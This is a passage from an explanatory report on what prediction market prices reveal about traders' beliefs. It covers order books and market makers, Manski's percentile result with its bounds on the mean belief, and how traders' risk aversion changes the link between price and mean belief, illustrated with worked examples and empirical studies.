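# What a prediction market price reveals about the spread of traders' beliefs

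## What is a market price, and what is the spread of beliefs?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payment depends on a future event, such as an election, a football match or next month's inflation figure. Most contracts are binary. A YES contract pays $1 if the event happens by a stated date and nothing if it does not, while a NO contract pays $1 in the opposite case. Someone who buys YES at 60 cents will either gain 40 cents or lose 60. The price, p, is the cost of a YES contract as a share of the $1 it may pay. People commonly take a price of 60 cents to suggest a 60% chance that the event will happen (Congressional Research Service, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, 2026).

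American exchanges have listed such contracts since the 1990s, at first on matters like bankruptcy counts and insured property losses. They added about five new ones a year from 2006 to 2020, and roughly 1,600 in 2025, by the Congressional Research Service's count. In *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, put 2025 trading on the markets registered with it at more than $25 billion. Trading on two leading exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, doubled between May and July 2026, mostly because of sports, according to Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) for the Pew Research Center.

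For the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket listed a separate pair of YES and NO contracts for each candidate. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the prices from trading records and found that on 17 October 2024 the latest YES price was about 62 cents for Donald Trump and 38 cents for Kamala Harris. After the election, each Trump YES contract paid $1 and each Harris YES contract paid nothing. This result does not show whether 62% was a good forecast, since events with a 62% chance fail to happen fairly often. Judging the accuracy of prices requires looking at many events, and accuracy is a separate question from what the traders believed.

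### How a price comes about

Kalshi and Polymarket both use an order book, a running list of the prices at which people have offered to trade. The best bid is the highest price anyone in the book will pay, the best ask is the lowest price anyone will accept, and the bid-ask spread is the gap between them. In the example in Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, buyers want 75,000 YES contracts at 71 cents and sellers offer 5,010 at 74 cents, so the bid-ask spread is 3 cents. Someone who wants to trade immediately can buy at 74 cents or sell at 71.

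YES and NO contracts can share one order book because a pair always pays exactly $1. An offer to buy YES at 71 cents is therefore equivalent to an offer to sell NO at 29 cents. Kalshi's *Getting Orderbook Data* explains that the exchange sends programmers only the bids for YES and NO, since subtracting a bid on one side from $1 gives the ask on the other. The fixed $1 payout also lets an exchange create a market's first contracts. If one person on Polymarket offers 60 cents for YES and another offers 40 cents for NO, the exchange uses their combined dollar to create one contract of each kind.

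At any moment, then, there are at least two prices, and a website has to choose one number to display. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. If the best bid is 34 cents and the best ask is 40, visitors see 37 cents, which the company interprets as a 37% probability, although nobody is offering to trade at that price. If the bid and ask are more than 10 cents apart, visitors see the price of the last trade instead, however long ago it happened.

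An order book is of little use when nobody has left an order in it. Some platforms get round this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it by formula after each trade. Manifold, a site where people bet play money called mana, combines the two methods: a new bet goes first to any waiting orders, and the program takes the rest. The program trades out of a pool of YES and NO contracts, and the fee for opening a question pays for that pool. For yes/no questions opened after 15 March 2022, the formula in Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* holds constant a weighted geometric mean of the two holdings. With equal weights this amounts to a simple rule:

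(YES contracts in the pool) × (NO contracts in the pool) = a constant

The price of YES is then the number of NO contracts divided by the total number of contracts in the pool.

Suppose the pool holds 100 of each. The price is 100/200, or 50%, and the constant is 10,000. A trader now spends 50 mana on YES. The program turns the money into 50 new pairs of contracts, which brings both holdings to 150, and then hands over YES contracts until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 150 NO and about 66.7 YES in the pool. The trader has received about 83.3 YES contracts at an average price of 0.60 mana, and the next visitor sees a price of 69%. With a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would have moved the price only to a little over 52%. In the small pool, one person has shifted "the probability" by 19 points, and nobody else had to take the other side of the bet or even be awake. (How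 far this matters in thin markets, where little money is on offer, is a subject of its own.)

### Who buys and who sells

Traders compare the price with their own beliefs. Suppose a trader gives the event probability q. To that trader, a YES contract is worth q dollars on average and costs p, so the expected profit is q − p. A NO contract is worth 1 − q on average and costs 1 − p, so the expected profit is p − q. A trader whose belief is above the price therefore has reason to buy YES, and one whose belief is below it has reason to buy NO or sell any YES contracts they hold. In Manifold's example, the price is 50 cents and the true chance is 60%, so each YES contract has an expected profit of 10 cents.

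The bid-ask spread complicates this a little. In the Kalshi book above, a trader who believes 80% expects to make 6 cents by buying YES at 74, and a trader who believes 60% expects to make 11 cents by buying NO at 29. Anyone whose belief lies between 71% and 74% has no reason to accept either offer. Some people also trade for reasons other than a difference of opinion. A business that would lose money if the event happened might buy YES as insurance, even at a price somewhat above its owner's belief.

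A purchase reveals little about how likely the buyer thinks the event is. Someone who puts the chance at 75% and someone who puts it at 99% will both buy at 74 cents. The size of the order might help tell them apart, but it also depends on how much money each has and how much each is willing to risk.

Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?*, an older help page, illustrates a 60-cent price with two people who both believe the chance of YES is 60%. Those two would have no reason to trade with each other. At 60 cents neither expects to gain, at 55 cents both want YES, and at 65 cents both want NO. If two people do take opposite sides at 60 cents, it is more likely that one thinks the chance is higher than 60% and the other thinks it is lower.

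### Real money, play money and no money

People stake real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi is federally regulated, and sports contracts reportedly make up more than 85% of its trading. Polymarket now has two venues, one of them for the United States, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026). It settles trades on a public blockchain, which allowed Jia and colleagues to assemble 1.9 billion filled orders, running up to 1 September 2026. Their records include the price, size and account addresses for each fill, but not the traders' beliefs, which the exchange doesn't collect.

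Manifold offers the same kind of contract with less at stake. New users get 1,000 mana free and can buy more, but they cannot turn mana back into cash. Manifold says its traders compete for prestige and a sense of progress. Anyone can open a question, and its creator normally decides how it resolves.

Metaculus is a forecast aggregator. Its figures look much like market prices, but they summarize stated beliefs rather than result from trades. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that, unlike traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, its forecasters buy no shares and stake no money. They compete for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes. Each forecaster moves a slider to a probability, and the site publishes a median of these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. A person with a strong opinion and a large bank balance counts for no more than anyone else who forecast on the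 same day, whereas on an exchange that person could buy one contract or 75,000.

### Three meanings of "spread"

In this report, the spread of beliefs means how much traders' beliefs differ. If one trader gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 80%, their beliefs are 60 percentage points apart. Two other quantities have similar names and are easier to observe.

A single person's uncertainty is different from the spread of beliefs across people. On a yes/no question, the belief q already expresses that person's uncertainty: someone at 50% is as unsure as possible, and someone at 99% is nearly certain. On questions about dates, such as when artificial general intelligence will arrive, Metaculus asks each forecaster for a whole curve, with more probability on some dates than others. If ten forecasters all submit the same curve, stretching from 2030 to 2060, each is very unsure, but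 the spread of beliefs among them is zero. If each is instead certain of a different year, none of them is unsure, but they disagree about as much as they can.

Analysts can draw a similar curve from prices. Polymarket lists separate contracts on monthly inflation of 0.1%, 0.2% and so on. Jia and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the prices of these contracts to get a mean and a standard deviation. That standard deviation measures how widely the curve spreads over possible inflation figures. It doesn't measure how much traders disagree, because traders who all believed in that same curve could produce the same prices.

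The other quantity is the bid-ask spread, which depends on the orders waiting to be filled. Kalshi notes that it tends to be small in highly liquid markets, where it is easy to trade a lot quickly. The bid-ask spread can be one cent even when traders' beliefs differ by much more than one percentage point. People who believe the probability is 10% and people who believe it is 90% can post orders a cent apart, because each wants the best price available and would rather not pay as much as they think the contract is worth.

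### Two crowds behind a price of 50 cents

A YES contract trades at 50 cents in each of two imaginary crowds of 100 traders, and every trader has $100 to bet. In the first crowd, everybody believes the chance of YES is 50%, so nobody expects to gain from buying either side at 50 cents. At 49 cents they would all want YES, and at 51 cents they would all want NO, so the price stays at 50 cents.

In the second crowd, 50 traders think the probability is 2% and 50 think it is 98%. At a price of 50 cents, each trader in the 98% group expects a profit of 48 cents on every YES contract, and each trader in the 2% group expects the same on every NO contract. If they all bet their $100, the 98% group orders 10,000 YES contracts and the 2% group orders 10,000 NO contracts. The orders match, and the price is again 50 cents.

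The mean belief, counting each trader once, is 50% in both crowds. The spread of beliefs is zero in the first and nearly as large as it can be in the second. The second crowd would probably trade much more, but someone who sees only the price cannot tell which crowd is behind it. Nor can they tell how accurate the traders' beliefs are. If the event is a fair coin toss, everyone in the first crowd is exactly right and everyone in the second is badly wrong.

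The same puzzle arises outside markets. In an example from Metaculus, the two forecasters on a question give 80% and 20%, and the published community figure is 50%, which neither of them believes. Metaculus's records still show the disagreement because they include both forecasts, whereas an exchange records only orders.

The beliefs behind a market price belong to the traders, and each trader may hold a different one. Polymarket overlooks this when it explains its prices under the heading "Prices Are Probabilities" and calls the price "the market's belief". The CFTC is more careful, saying that prices "offer informational value as to the probability" of the event. In 2004, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election was trading at about 70% of its payout, *The Predictions of Prediction Markets*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported the economist Charles Manski's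 argument that, under certain assumptions, such a price reveals nothing about the spread of traders' beliefs.

Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to insure against a drought, and a contract on that drought trades at 50 cents. If every trader puts the chance at 50%, asking another one would only produce the same answer. If the traders are split between 2% and 98%, at least half of them are badly wrong, and finding out what each side is relying on could change the farmer's own estimate a lot before any money is spent.

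## What does the price reveal if every trader stakes a whole budget?

For years, researchers studying prediction markets called the price a "market probability" without showing why it should be one. Most of them worked with the Iowa Electronic Markets, which opened in 1988 and became well known for contracts on US elections. Some appealed to economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices bring together knowledge no single person has. Charles Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, found this "uncomfortably vague". He worked out what one could learn about traders' beliefs from the price in a simple market where the rules for how everybody bets are known exactly. His final version (2005), which a journal published in 2006, is shorter and has the same main results.

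### How everybody bets

Manski's traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected winnings. Each has a belief, q, and a fixed budget, and takes the price as given, ignoring any effect of their own order on it. Budgets are unrelated to beliefs, so traders who think the event likely are no richer on average than traders who think it unlikely. There are very many traders, and their beliefs vary smoothly enough that practically nobody's belief exactly equals the price. Manski suggested that these assumptions might be a best case for inferring beliefs from a price.

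Under these assumptions, a trader whose belief is even slightly above the price spends the whole budget on YES, and a trader whose belief is slightly below it spends the whole budget on NO. A dollar buys 1/p YES contracts, and the buyer expects each to pay q on average, so the expected return on the dollar is q/p, which is more than a dollar whenever q is above p. The hundredth dollar earns the same expected return as the first because buying more doesn't raise the price, and the buyer doesn't mind risking a larger loss.

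Fixed budgets keep demand finite. With unlimited credit, these traders would want infinitely many contracts at any price other than their own belief. Assuming that traders take the price as given is reasonable in a large market but not in a small one. For example, the Manifold trader who moved a price from 50% to 69% with 50 mana would have had good reason to stop earlier, because their own buying raised the price.

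### From bets to a price

Of the $1 that each pair of contracts costs, the YES buyer pays p and the NO buyer pays the rest. Since everyone stakes everything, all the money in the market goes into such pairs, and the YES buyers must have put up a share p of it. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the people with a share p of the money are also a share p of the traders. And the YES buyers are exactly the traders whose beliefs are above the price. So:

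p = the share of traders whose belief is above p

Manski reaches this through supply and demand. Let Y be the traders' combined budget in dollars and S the share of traders whose belief is above p. Those traders have S × Y dollars, which buys S × Y / p YES contracts. Each dollar in the market creates one pair, so the supply of YES contracts is Y. Demand equals supply when

S × Y / p = Y, which simplifies to S = p.

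The same calculation for NO gives 1 − p as the share of traders whose belief is below the price.

As p rises from 0 to 1, the share of traders with beliefs above p falls from 100% to zero, so only one price can satisfy the equation. Suppose beliefs range evenly from 50% to 100%. At 75 cents, half of the traders want YES, but YES buyers would have to put up three-quarters of the money, so the price falls. At 66.7 cents, two-thirds of the traders have beliefs above the price, and the market balances. This price is below both the mean and the median belief, which are 75%.

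The price is a percentile of traders' beliefs, and the price itself determines which one. A price of 75 cents is the 25th percentile, because a quarter of the traders put the probability below 75%. A price of 10 cents is the 90th percentile. The price is guaranteed to be the median only at 50 cents.

### How far the mean belief can be from the price

The equation determines how many traders have beliefs on each side of the price, but not how far those beliefs are from it. Because every belief must be between 0% and 100%, the equation still puts limits on the mean belief.

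To get the highest possible mean, suppose every YES buyer is certain that the event will happen and every NO buyer's belief is just below the price. A share p of the traders then believe 1, and a share 1 − p believe almost p:

upper limit = p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = 2p − p²

To get the lowest, suppose every YES buyer's belief is just above the price and every NO buyer thinks the event impossible:

lower limit = p × p + (1 − p) × 0 = p²

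The mean can get arbitrarily close to either limit without reaching it. Mixing the two extreme crowds in different proportions produces every mean in between. The range is 2p(1 − p) wide, and the price is always its midpoint.

| Price | Lower limit of mean belief | Upper limit of mean belief | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.25% | 9.75% | 9.5 points |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 75 cents | 56.25% | 93.75% | 37.5 points |

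Manski concludes that prices near zero or $1 are very informative about the mean belief, while prices near 50 cents are much less so. This is true in percentage points. For rare events people often care more about ratios, and by that measure 5 cents is the least informative price in the table, because the upper limit is 39 times the lower one, compared with three times at 50 cents. A price of 5 cents could come from a crowd in which 95% of traders think the event impossible and the others put its probability just above 5%, or from one in which 5% are sure it will happen and the others put its probability just below 5%.

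The 75-cent case is Manski's own example. In late 2002 and early 2003 Tradesports, an online betting exchange based in Ireland, offered "Saddam Securities", which paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer leader of Iraq by a given date. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, interpreted the price as the probability of war by that date. At the beginning of October 2002, the contract with a June 2003 deadline was trading at 75% of its payout. In Manski's model, this means that 75% of traders put the chance of Saddam's ouster above 75%, and that their mean belief was somewhere between about 56% and 94%. (The 2004 draft prints the upper limit as 0.935, but the formula gives 0.9375.)

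The difference affects the oil prices that Leigh and colleagues projected. They estimated that a 10-point rise in the probability of war added about $1 to the price of a barrel. With oil at $35 and the probability at 75%, they projected a price of $27.50 without war and $37.50 with it. With the same $1 estimate but a probability of 56%, the projections become about $29.40 and $39.40. Oil prices moved closely with the contract, which gave them reason to take it seriously. This suggests that the contract responded to war news, but it could have done so whether the traders' mean belief was 56%, 75% or 94%.

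### Three crowds at 60 cents

In each of these crowds there are 100 traders with $100 each, and the price is 60 cents.

| Crowd | 60 traders believe | 40 traders believe | Mean belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near agreement | 61% | 59% | 60.2% |
| Polarized | 98% | 2% | 59.6% |
| Lukewarm or dismissive | 61% | 1% | 37% |

In every case, 60 traders spend $6,000 on YES and get 10,000 contracts at 60 cents. The other 40 spend $4,000 on NO and get 10,000 contracts at 40 cents. The crowd in near agreement and the polarized crowd have almost the same mean belief despite their very different spreads, as did the two crowds at 50 cents. The lukewarm or dismissive crowd has a mean far below the price. If its 60 YES buyers put the probability at just over 60% and its 40 NO buyers put it at almost zero, the mean would be close to 36%, the lower limit for a price of 60 cents.

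The amount of trading is the same too. Even a complete record of who bought what wouldn't distinguish these crowds, because a trader with a one-point edge bets as much as one with a 38-point edge. If something pushed the price up to 65 cents, all 60 YES buyers in the crowd in near agreement would prefer NO, while nobody in the polarized crowd would change sides.

This is why Manski writes that the price "reveals nothing about the dispersion of traders' beliefs". The price would stay the same even if every trader's belief moved halfway towards it, which would halve the spread. But "nothing" is slightly too strong. At a price of 5 cents, 95% of the traders must have beliefs below 5%, which leaves less room for disagreement than a price of 50 cents does. The price never sets a minimum for the spread, because the traders may almost all agree at any price.

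The result depends heavily on the assumption that traders stake their whole budgets. In the crowd that nearly agrees, a trader who believes the probability is 61% stakes $100 for an expected profit of $1.67 and accepts a 39% chance of losing everything. Few people would do this with money they cared about. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied to Manski that the price is usually close to the mean belief in a broad class of models.

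### What a price of 70 cents does not mean

PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know* uses an imaginary contract on Taylor Swift getting married in Tuscany, and explains that a price of 30 cents means the community of traders thinks there is a 30% chance. In Manski's model, that price means 30% of the traders put the chance above 30% and the others put it below. Their mean estimate could be anything from 9% to 51%, and there may be no trader who thinks the chance is 30%.

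In Manski's equation, a price of 70 cents means that 70% of traders put the chance of the event above 70%. Another easy mistake is to read the price as a vote, with 70% of traders expecting the event to happen. If expecting an event means giving it more than a 50% chance, the share who expect it could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, since the NO buyers might all believe 65%. At 30 cents, that share could be anywhere from zero to 30%. It would be zero if every YES buyer believed 35%, because they would buy the contract as cheap while still thinking the event probably wouldn't happen.

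Marginal Revolution correctly reported Manski's reading of the 2004 contract on George W. Bush's re-election. On that reading, 70% of traders believed Bush's chance was above 70%, and the mean belief was between 49% and 91%. A mean belief near 49% would make Bush a slight underdog, even though most traders thought he was a clear favourite.

The traders are also not a sample of the public, as Nathaniel Rakich, managing editor of the election news site Votebeat, points out in the Columbia Journalism Review's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026). He describes market odds as the conventional wisdom of people who bet on elections. Manski thought it might be better to ask people for their probabilities directly.

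### When richer traders have different beliefs

Counting traders works only if budgets are unrelated to beliefs. Otherwise one has to count dollars:

p = the share of the money that belongs to traders whose belief is above p

Suppose 10 traders have $2,100 each and believe an event has a 90% chance, while 90 traders have $100 each and believe it has a 20% chance. The rich traders have $21,000 of the $30,000 in the market, so the price is 70 cents. At that price they buy 30,000 YES contracts, and the other traders buy 30,000 NO contracts with their $9,000. Only 10% of the traders believe the chance is above 70%.

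The mean belief, counting each trader once, is 27%, well outside the range of 49% to 91% that the formula gives for a price of 70 cents. The wealth-weighted mean belief, which counts each trader in proportion to their money, is 69% and falls inside that range. As Manski points out, the equation still holds if one treats the dollars as the population, and the limits then apply to the wealth-weighted mean. Someone who sees only the price and doesn't know how traders' wealth and beliefs are related can't put any useful limits on the average trader's belief.

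### The same equation at the racetrack

Manski derived his equation independently, but the economist Mukhtar Ali had published it in 1977 in a study of horse racing. Racetracks use pari-mutuel betting, in which all the bets go into one pool and the people who backed the winner share it after the track takes its cut. The "price" of a horse is the fraction of the pool bet on it. If there are two horses, the track takes no cut, and the bettors are risk-neutral and all wager the same amount, the price equals the share of bettors who think the horse's probability of winning is higher than its price.

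Ali wanted to explain the favourite-longshot bias, in which likely winners are underpriced and unlikely ones overpriced. He also assumed that the median bettor's belief is correct. In the earlier crowd, whose beliefs range evenly from 50% to 100%, the median is 75% but the price is only 66.7 cents. Under Ali's assumption, the favourite's true chance is 75%, so its price is too low, and the other horse's price of 33.3 cents is too high for its 25% chance. This bias can arise even if no bettor enjoys long odds or misjudges small probabilities.

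The price in Manski's equation can arise even if bettors don't know the final odds when they place their bets. In *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, Brown and Lin (2003) studied bettors who arrive one at a time, see how the money is divided so far, and put a dollar on whichever horse looks like the best value. They proved that the division of the money settles at that price. They also showed that, for a common family of belief distributions, the price of the favourite in a two-horse race is below the bettors' mean belief. This could explain the bias, but other researchers attribute it to a taste for risky bets or to mistakes about probabilities, and studies of racing in Hong Kong and Japan have found exceptions to the bias.

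Marginal Revolution objected that if Manski could show that market estimates were biased, he should be able to make money by trading on the bias. Ali's version does suggest backing favourites, but that only works if the median belief is right. Manski assumes nothing about who is right. A gap between the price and the mean belief is an opportunity to profit only when the mean belief is the better forecast. In that same crowd's market, the favourite would be overpriced at 66.7 cents if its true chance were 60%, and someone who bought it because the mean belief was 75% would lose money on average.

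## How does risk aversion change what the price averages?

Manski's traders stake $100 whether they disagree with the price by one point or by 38. Most people would bet less on the smaller disagreement because they are risk-averse, meaning that losing $100 would hurt them more than winning $100 would please them. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz put risk-averse traders into Manski's market but kept his other main assumptions, including that traders' wealth is unrelated to their beliefs.

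### Log utility

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which gives the value a person places on each level of wealth. Under log utility, that value is the logarithm of wealth. Doubling a person's wealth therefore raises utility by as much as halving it lowers it. Losing everything is infinitely bad, so a person with log utility never stakes a whole budget on something uncertain.

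Suppose a trader with wealth y and belief q buys x YES contracts at price p. The trader will have y + x(1 − p) if the event happens and y − xp if it doesn't, and so chooses x to maximize expected utility:

q × log(y + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) × log(y − xp)

At the best x, the expected benefit of one more contract if the event happens just balances its expected cost if the event doesn't:

q(1 − p) / (y + x(1 − p)) = (1 − q)p / (y − xp)

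Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

A negative x means the trader buys NO. At a price of 60 cents, a trader with $100 who believes the probability is 61% spends $2.50 on about 4 YES contracts, and one who believes it is 98% spends $95 on about 158.

For the market to balance, YES and NO purchases must match, so everyone's x must add up to zero. The term p(1 − p) is the same for everybody and drops out, which leaves:

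p = (sum of y × q) / (sum of y)

This is the wealth-weighted mean belief. If wealth is unrelated to belief, it equals the ordinary mean belief, however the beliefs are distributed.

In Manski's market, three crowds with very different beliefs all produced a price of 60 cents. Under log utility, the price would be 60.2 cents for the crowd in near agreement, 59.6 for the polarized crowd and 37 for the crowd that was lukewarm or dismissive. The third crowd's price would then differ clearly from the others, but the first two prices would still be less than a cent apart, despite the extreme difference in how much those crowds disagree.

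Economists still use this kind of straight-line demand. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) starts from it and describes the resulting money-weighted average as a benchmark that may not hold when traders differ in budgets or attitudes to risk.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

Someone with log utility bets twice as much after becoming twice as rich. Under another standard assumption, constant absolute risk aversion, the size of the bet doesn't depend on wealth at all. The utility of wealth w is −e^(−cw), where a larger c means more risk aversion. Its inverse, 1/c, is the trader's risk tolerance. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, derived the price that such traders produce. The condition for the best purchase is now:

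q(1 − p) × e^(−c(1 − p)x) = (1 − q)p × e^(cpx)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives:

x = (1/c) × [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

The log-odds of q is log(q/(1 − q)). It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, and has the same values with a minus sign at 10%, 1% and 0.1%. On this scale the step from 99% to 99.9% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%.

Setting total purchases to zero again gives the price:

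log-odds of the price = average of the traders' log-odds, weighted by risk tolerance

Statisticians already used this average to combine experts' forecasts, but they had no agreed way to decide how much each expert should count. In Pennock and Wellman's market, a trader who tolerates twice as much risk counts twice as much, whether or not they know more. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) gives an example with two traders who put an event's probability at 10% and 90%, so their mean belief is 50%. The price is 25 cents if the second trader is three times as risk-averse as the first, and 75 cents if their levels of risk aversion are swapped.

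### One crowd, five prices

Suppose 100 traders have $100 each. Half believe an event has a 50% chance and half believe it has a 1% chance, so the mean belief is 25.5%.

If everyone stakes everything, each side has $5,000 and the price is 50 cents. Under log utility, the price is the mean belief, 25.5 cents. At that price, each 50% believer spends about $33 on YES and each doubter spends about $96 on NO, and both get about 129 contracts. Under constant absolute risk aversion with equal risk tolerance, the price reflects the average of the two groups' log-odds, which are 0 and −4.6. The average is −2.3, which gives a price of about 9 cents.

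There are also cases in between. Economists often measure attitudes to risk by relative risk aversion, where 0 is risk-neutral, 1 is log utility, and higher numbers mean more caution. The table includes two more points on this scale and shows what happens if the doubters become more doubtful.

| Traders' attitude to risk | Price if doubters believe 1% | Price if doubters believe 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
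| Stake everything (relative risk aversion 0) | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Relative risk aversion 1/3 | 37 cents | 37 cents |
| Log utility (relative risk aversion 1) | 25.5 cents | 25.05 cents |
| Relative risk aversion 5 | 13 cents | 8 cents |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 9 cents | 3 cents |

The beliefs are the same throughout each column, but the highest price is more than five times the lowest. When traders are more cautious, they all bet less, but those who disagree only moderately with the price cut their bets the most. Traders with extreme beliefs then account for a larger share of the betting, and here those traders are all on the NO side.

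The second column also shows that the price can depend heavily on a distinction few people could defend. When the doubters' belief falls from 1% to 0.1%, the mean belief falls by less than half a percentage point, but under constant absolute risk aversion the price falls by two-thirds.

### When the price equals the mean

Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, also proved that the price equals the mean belief when traders have log utility. A paper by He and Treich showed that if all traders have the same wealth and the same utility function, log utility is the only one for which the price equals the mean whatever the distribution of beliefs.

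For particular distributions of beliefs, the price can also equal the mean belief under other utility functions. If beliefs are symmetric around 50% and only one price balances the market, that price is 50 cents under any shared utility function, because swapping YES and NO would leave the crowd unchanged. He and Treich give an example in which more than one price balances the market. Traders in it have an unusual utility function that makes them more risk-averse as they get richer, and beliefs of 10% and 90% are compatible with prices of about 24, 50 and 76 cents.

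He and Treich proved that if beliefs are instead symmetric around another number, such as 30%, traders who are less risk-averse than log utility implies produce a price between the mean belief and 50 cents, while more risk-averse traders produce a price further from 50 cents than the mean is. Gjerstad had already proved this for much of the range of relative risk aversion. If the mean belief is accurate, the first group therefore creates a favourite-longshot bias, and the second creates the opposite.

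This rule is not a reliable way to correct a price, because it can fail when beliefs are lopsided. In another of He and Treich's examples, three-quarters of traders put the probability at 10%, a quarter put it at 90%, and relative risk aversion is 1/2. These traders are less risk-averse than traders with log utility and their mean belief is 30%, so the rule implies a price above 30 cents, but the price is actually 27.2 cents.

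Two further results weaken the link between price and mean even when traders are equally wealthy and equally cautious.

- **Outside stakes.** Suppose every trader has log utility and $100, and will receive another $50 from elsewhere if the event happens. They would all like to insure against its not happening, which makes NO more expensive. With a mean belief of 50%, He and Treich's formula gives a YES price of 40 cents.
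- **More than two outcomes.** In a three-horse race, suppose one bettor gives the horses chances of 50%, 5% and 45%, while another gives them 50%, 45% and 5%. Both believe that the first horse has a 50% chance. Under constant absolute risk aversion, its price is nevertheless 62.5 cents if people can bet on each horse separately. If the only contract is on whether the first horse wins, the price is 50 cents. Log utility avoids this problem, since each horse's price is then its mean belief.

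The horse-race example shows that disagreement about some outcomes can change the price of an outcome everyone agrees on. For this reason alone, the price of a contract from a long list should differ somewhat from the price of a single yes/no contract on the same event.

### How big is the gap in practice?

Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated how far the price would usually be from the mean belief. They spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points and calculated the price for traders who stake everything and for traders with relative risk aversion of 1/3, 1, 3 and 20. The gap was typically within one percentage point, though larger for traders who stake everything. It grew when they doubled the range to 20 points, but remained small for standard levels of risk aversion. It was largest at prices near $0 and $1, and generally very small between 20 and 80 cents. Other utility functions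 and distributions of beliefs gave similar results.

This is because almost all of these traders behave roughly like log-utility traders when their beliefs are within 10 to 20 points of the price. Their demand curves bend noticeably only when their beliefs are further from the price. The exception is the trader who stakes everything, whose demand jumps from all NO to all YES when their belief crosses the price.

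Gjerstad's calculations cover much wider disagreement. In five dome-shaped distributions of beliefs, the most extreme traders' beliefs were 60 to 100 points apart. With relative risk aversion between 0.68 and 0.97, a range Gjerstad took from earlier estimates, the price was always within 0.8 cents of the mean belief. Most traders in these distributions were near the middle, and the means were all between 30% and 70%.

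Wolfers and Zitzewitz concede that their generalization may fail when beliefs are very widely spread, especially if the distribution has two peaks. The crowd split between 50% and 1% has two peaks, and at a relative risk aversion of 5 its price is more than 12 points below the mean. Gjerstad considered single-peaked beliefs more plausible than Manski's extreme cases. That seems right for an ordinary football match, but it is less obvious for questions that divide people into camps that find each other's theories absurd.

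They also call Manski's model "a worst-case scenario", which goes too far. In Manski's market, the price and the mean belief can never be more than 25 points apart. But if 90 traders put the chance at 50%, 10 put it at one in a billion, and all 100 have the same constant absolute risk aversion, the gap is about 34 points. The mean belief is 45%, but the 10 nearly certain traders pull the price down to about 11 cents.

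### Football fans and small investors

To measure how risk-averse traders are, we would ideally know their beliefs as well as the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found two datasets that come close to this, but both record the beliefs of people other than the traders.

The first came from Probability Football, a free contest in which players estimated each team's chance of winning every National Football League game in a season. The data cover the 2000 to 2003 seasons and include 1.4 million forecasts, from about 1,320 players per game. A player who gave probability q to a team earned 100 − 400(1 − q)² points if it won and 100 − 400q² if it lost. Someone who said 50% always got zero, while someone who said 100% got either 100 points or −300. Under this rule, players earn the most points on average by stating what they believe. The top three won cash, which gave players some reason to gamble on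 extreme answers. Wolfers and Zitzewitz left out the roughly 40% of players who said 0 or 100% in at least a tenth of their games.

They then compared the remaining forecasts with real-money market prices for the same games. Prices were generally close to the mean forecast but somewhat further from 50 cents, as one would expect if traders were more cautious than those with log utility. Given these forecasts, their model came closest to reproducing the actual prices with a relative risk aversion of 5.

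The second set of data came from the Michigan Survey of Consumers, which asked people for the probability that a $1,000 investment in a diversified stock fund would grow by at least 10% in the next year. Their answers varied widely, averaging 31% with a standard deviation of 25 points. No exchange offered a contract on exactly this question, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated what its price would have been from the prices of stock-index options. This time, a relative risk aversion of 1 or 2 fitted best. The survey also asked for the probability that the fund would rise at all. Those answers were roughly symmetric around 50% and the estimated price was close to 50 cents, so a wide range of attitudes to risk fitted equally well, as the theory predicts.

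Both tests count against the idea that traders stake everything, but they are much weaker as measurements of risk aversion, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge. Prices for football games might have been further from 50 cents because the traders knew more than the contest's players and were more confident. In 2003, two mock contestants who copied prices from two different markets finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000, though that concerns the prices' accuracy, not traders' beliefs. The stock-market comparison is weak because the model leaves out traders' outside stakes. Investors are already richer when stocks rise, and a stake of that kind lowers a price below the mean belief.

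The estimates of relative risk aversion also vary. Raising it from 1 to 5 changes the price little when traders' beliefs are close together. For the crowd split between 50% and 1%, it lowers the price from 25.5 cents to 13.

### A test with known beliefs

In a laboratory, researchers can give traders their information and so calculate what the traders should believe. For *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin (2026) recruited 440 people and divided them into 40 markets of 11. They first measured risk aversion by asking each person how much of a sum of money to put into a gamble. In each session, they placed the more cautious half in one market and the bolder half in another, without telling them why.

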